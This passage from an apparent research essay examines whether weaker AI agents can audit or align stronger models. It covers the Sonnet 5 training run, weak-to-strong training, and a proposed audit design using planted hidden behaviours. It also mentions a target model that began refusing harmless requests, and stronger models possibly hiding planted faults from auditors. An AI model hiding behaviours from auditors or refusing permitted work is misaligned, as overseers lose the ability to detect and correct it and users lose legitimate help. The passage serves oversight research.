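In another run, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model research a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, with an ECI score of 156, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with a score of 158. The early version had some initial training on alignment-related data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

Sonnet had to reduce all ten failures together. It could only create training data, not change the training method, and its score came from Petri audits. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested.

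In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The result is striking, but the two models were only two ECI points apart, and Sonnet 5 is itself highly capable, so it would not be chosen as a model too weak to be dangerous. Sonnet's solution was also selected for its score on these audits, which favours it in the comparison with the released model. Anthropic's full training had to serve many purposes that the ten measures don't cover, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether Sonnet's improvements would survive extensive further training.

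The restrictions on refusals probably mattered a lot. In a similar run, Opus 4.8 agents spent a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but failed because the model had started refusing harmless requests, and the best acceptable attempt got 22.

Above all, the Sonnet run tested training a model against a score, not explaining its internals. Sonnet could write examples, have the model trained on them, and keep whatever improved the audit, without having to work out why the early version misbehaved. An interpretability agent has no such score when it looks for a fault that nobody has described. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem for their own method, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark.

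Some agents in the main experiments used model internals. On sycophancy, the winning method steered the target's activations away from flattery, collected its better answers, and trained it on those. This shows that an agent can use a steering vector effectively, but the agent was far stronger than its target, and the method's success didn't depend on a correct account of what the vector represented.

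Research on weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weak model's imperfect supervision, has a similar limit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) relates the problem to how people could align models smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for better ways to train models like this, and the agents outperformed human researchers. If a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weak teacher, supervising a task may take less ability than performing it, which gives the first premise some indirect support. But the teacher only has to bring out what the student can already do, while an investigator has to describe correctly what the student is doing.

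### Varying both strengths in one audit

Researchers could run the same audit with several investigators on several targets to find out how *m*(*T*) changes with the target, using *AuditBench* as a template. With four investigators, four base models as targets, the 14 planted behaviours from *AuditBench* and 16 runs per combination, this would take 4 × 4 × 14 × 16 = 3,584 investigations for one set of tools, fewer than a third of the number in *AuditBench*.

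If *P* is the chance that an investigator finds the planted behaviour, a simple model of the results would be

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *βc*ᵢ − *γc*ₜ

*β* measures how much a stronger investigator helps, *γ* how much a stronger target hurts, and *α* sets the overall difficulty. If *β* and *γ* are equal, only the gap in strength between investigator and target matters. For a developer who wants to keep the investigator fixed, *γ* matters most. Suppose a weak agent finds half the faults in today's target, and the next target is 30 ECI points stronger. The agent would still find 43% of the faults if *γ* were 0.01 per point, but only 5% if it were 0.1.

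The faults would have to be equally visible in every target. Stronger models might learn a planted behaviour more thoroughly or hide it better, so researchers would need to measure how often each target shows the behaviour and adjust the training until the rates match. They would also need comparable tools for each target. If the strongest target had a worse SAE than the others, researchers would blame the weak agent for failures the SAE caused. Running the audit once with only black-box tools would help to separate the effect of the SAE from that of the agent's weakness.

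Investigators and targets should come from several model families, and researchers should report results for closely related pairs separately because of privileged access. To separate the effects of size and ability, the set could include models of similar size from different years. To test the effect of subject knowledge, researchers could quiz each investigator beforehand and plant some faults in fields where the weaker ones did badly. They would also need unaltered copies of each target to count false alarms, because a weak agent might keep up its success rate by guessing more freely.

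The audit would estimate only *m*(*T*). To compare *m*(*T*) with *d*, researchers would also have to test each backbone for dangerous abilities, with the same tools and running time it had as an investigator.
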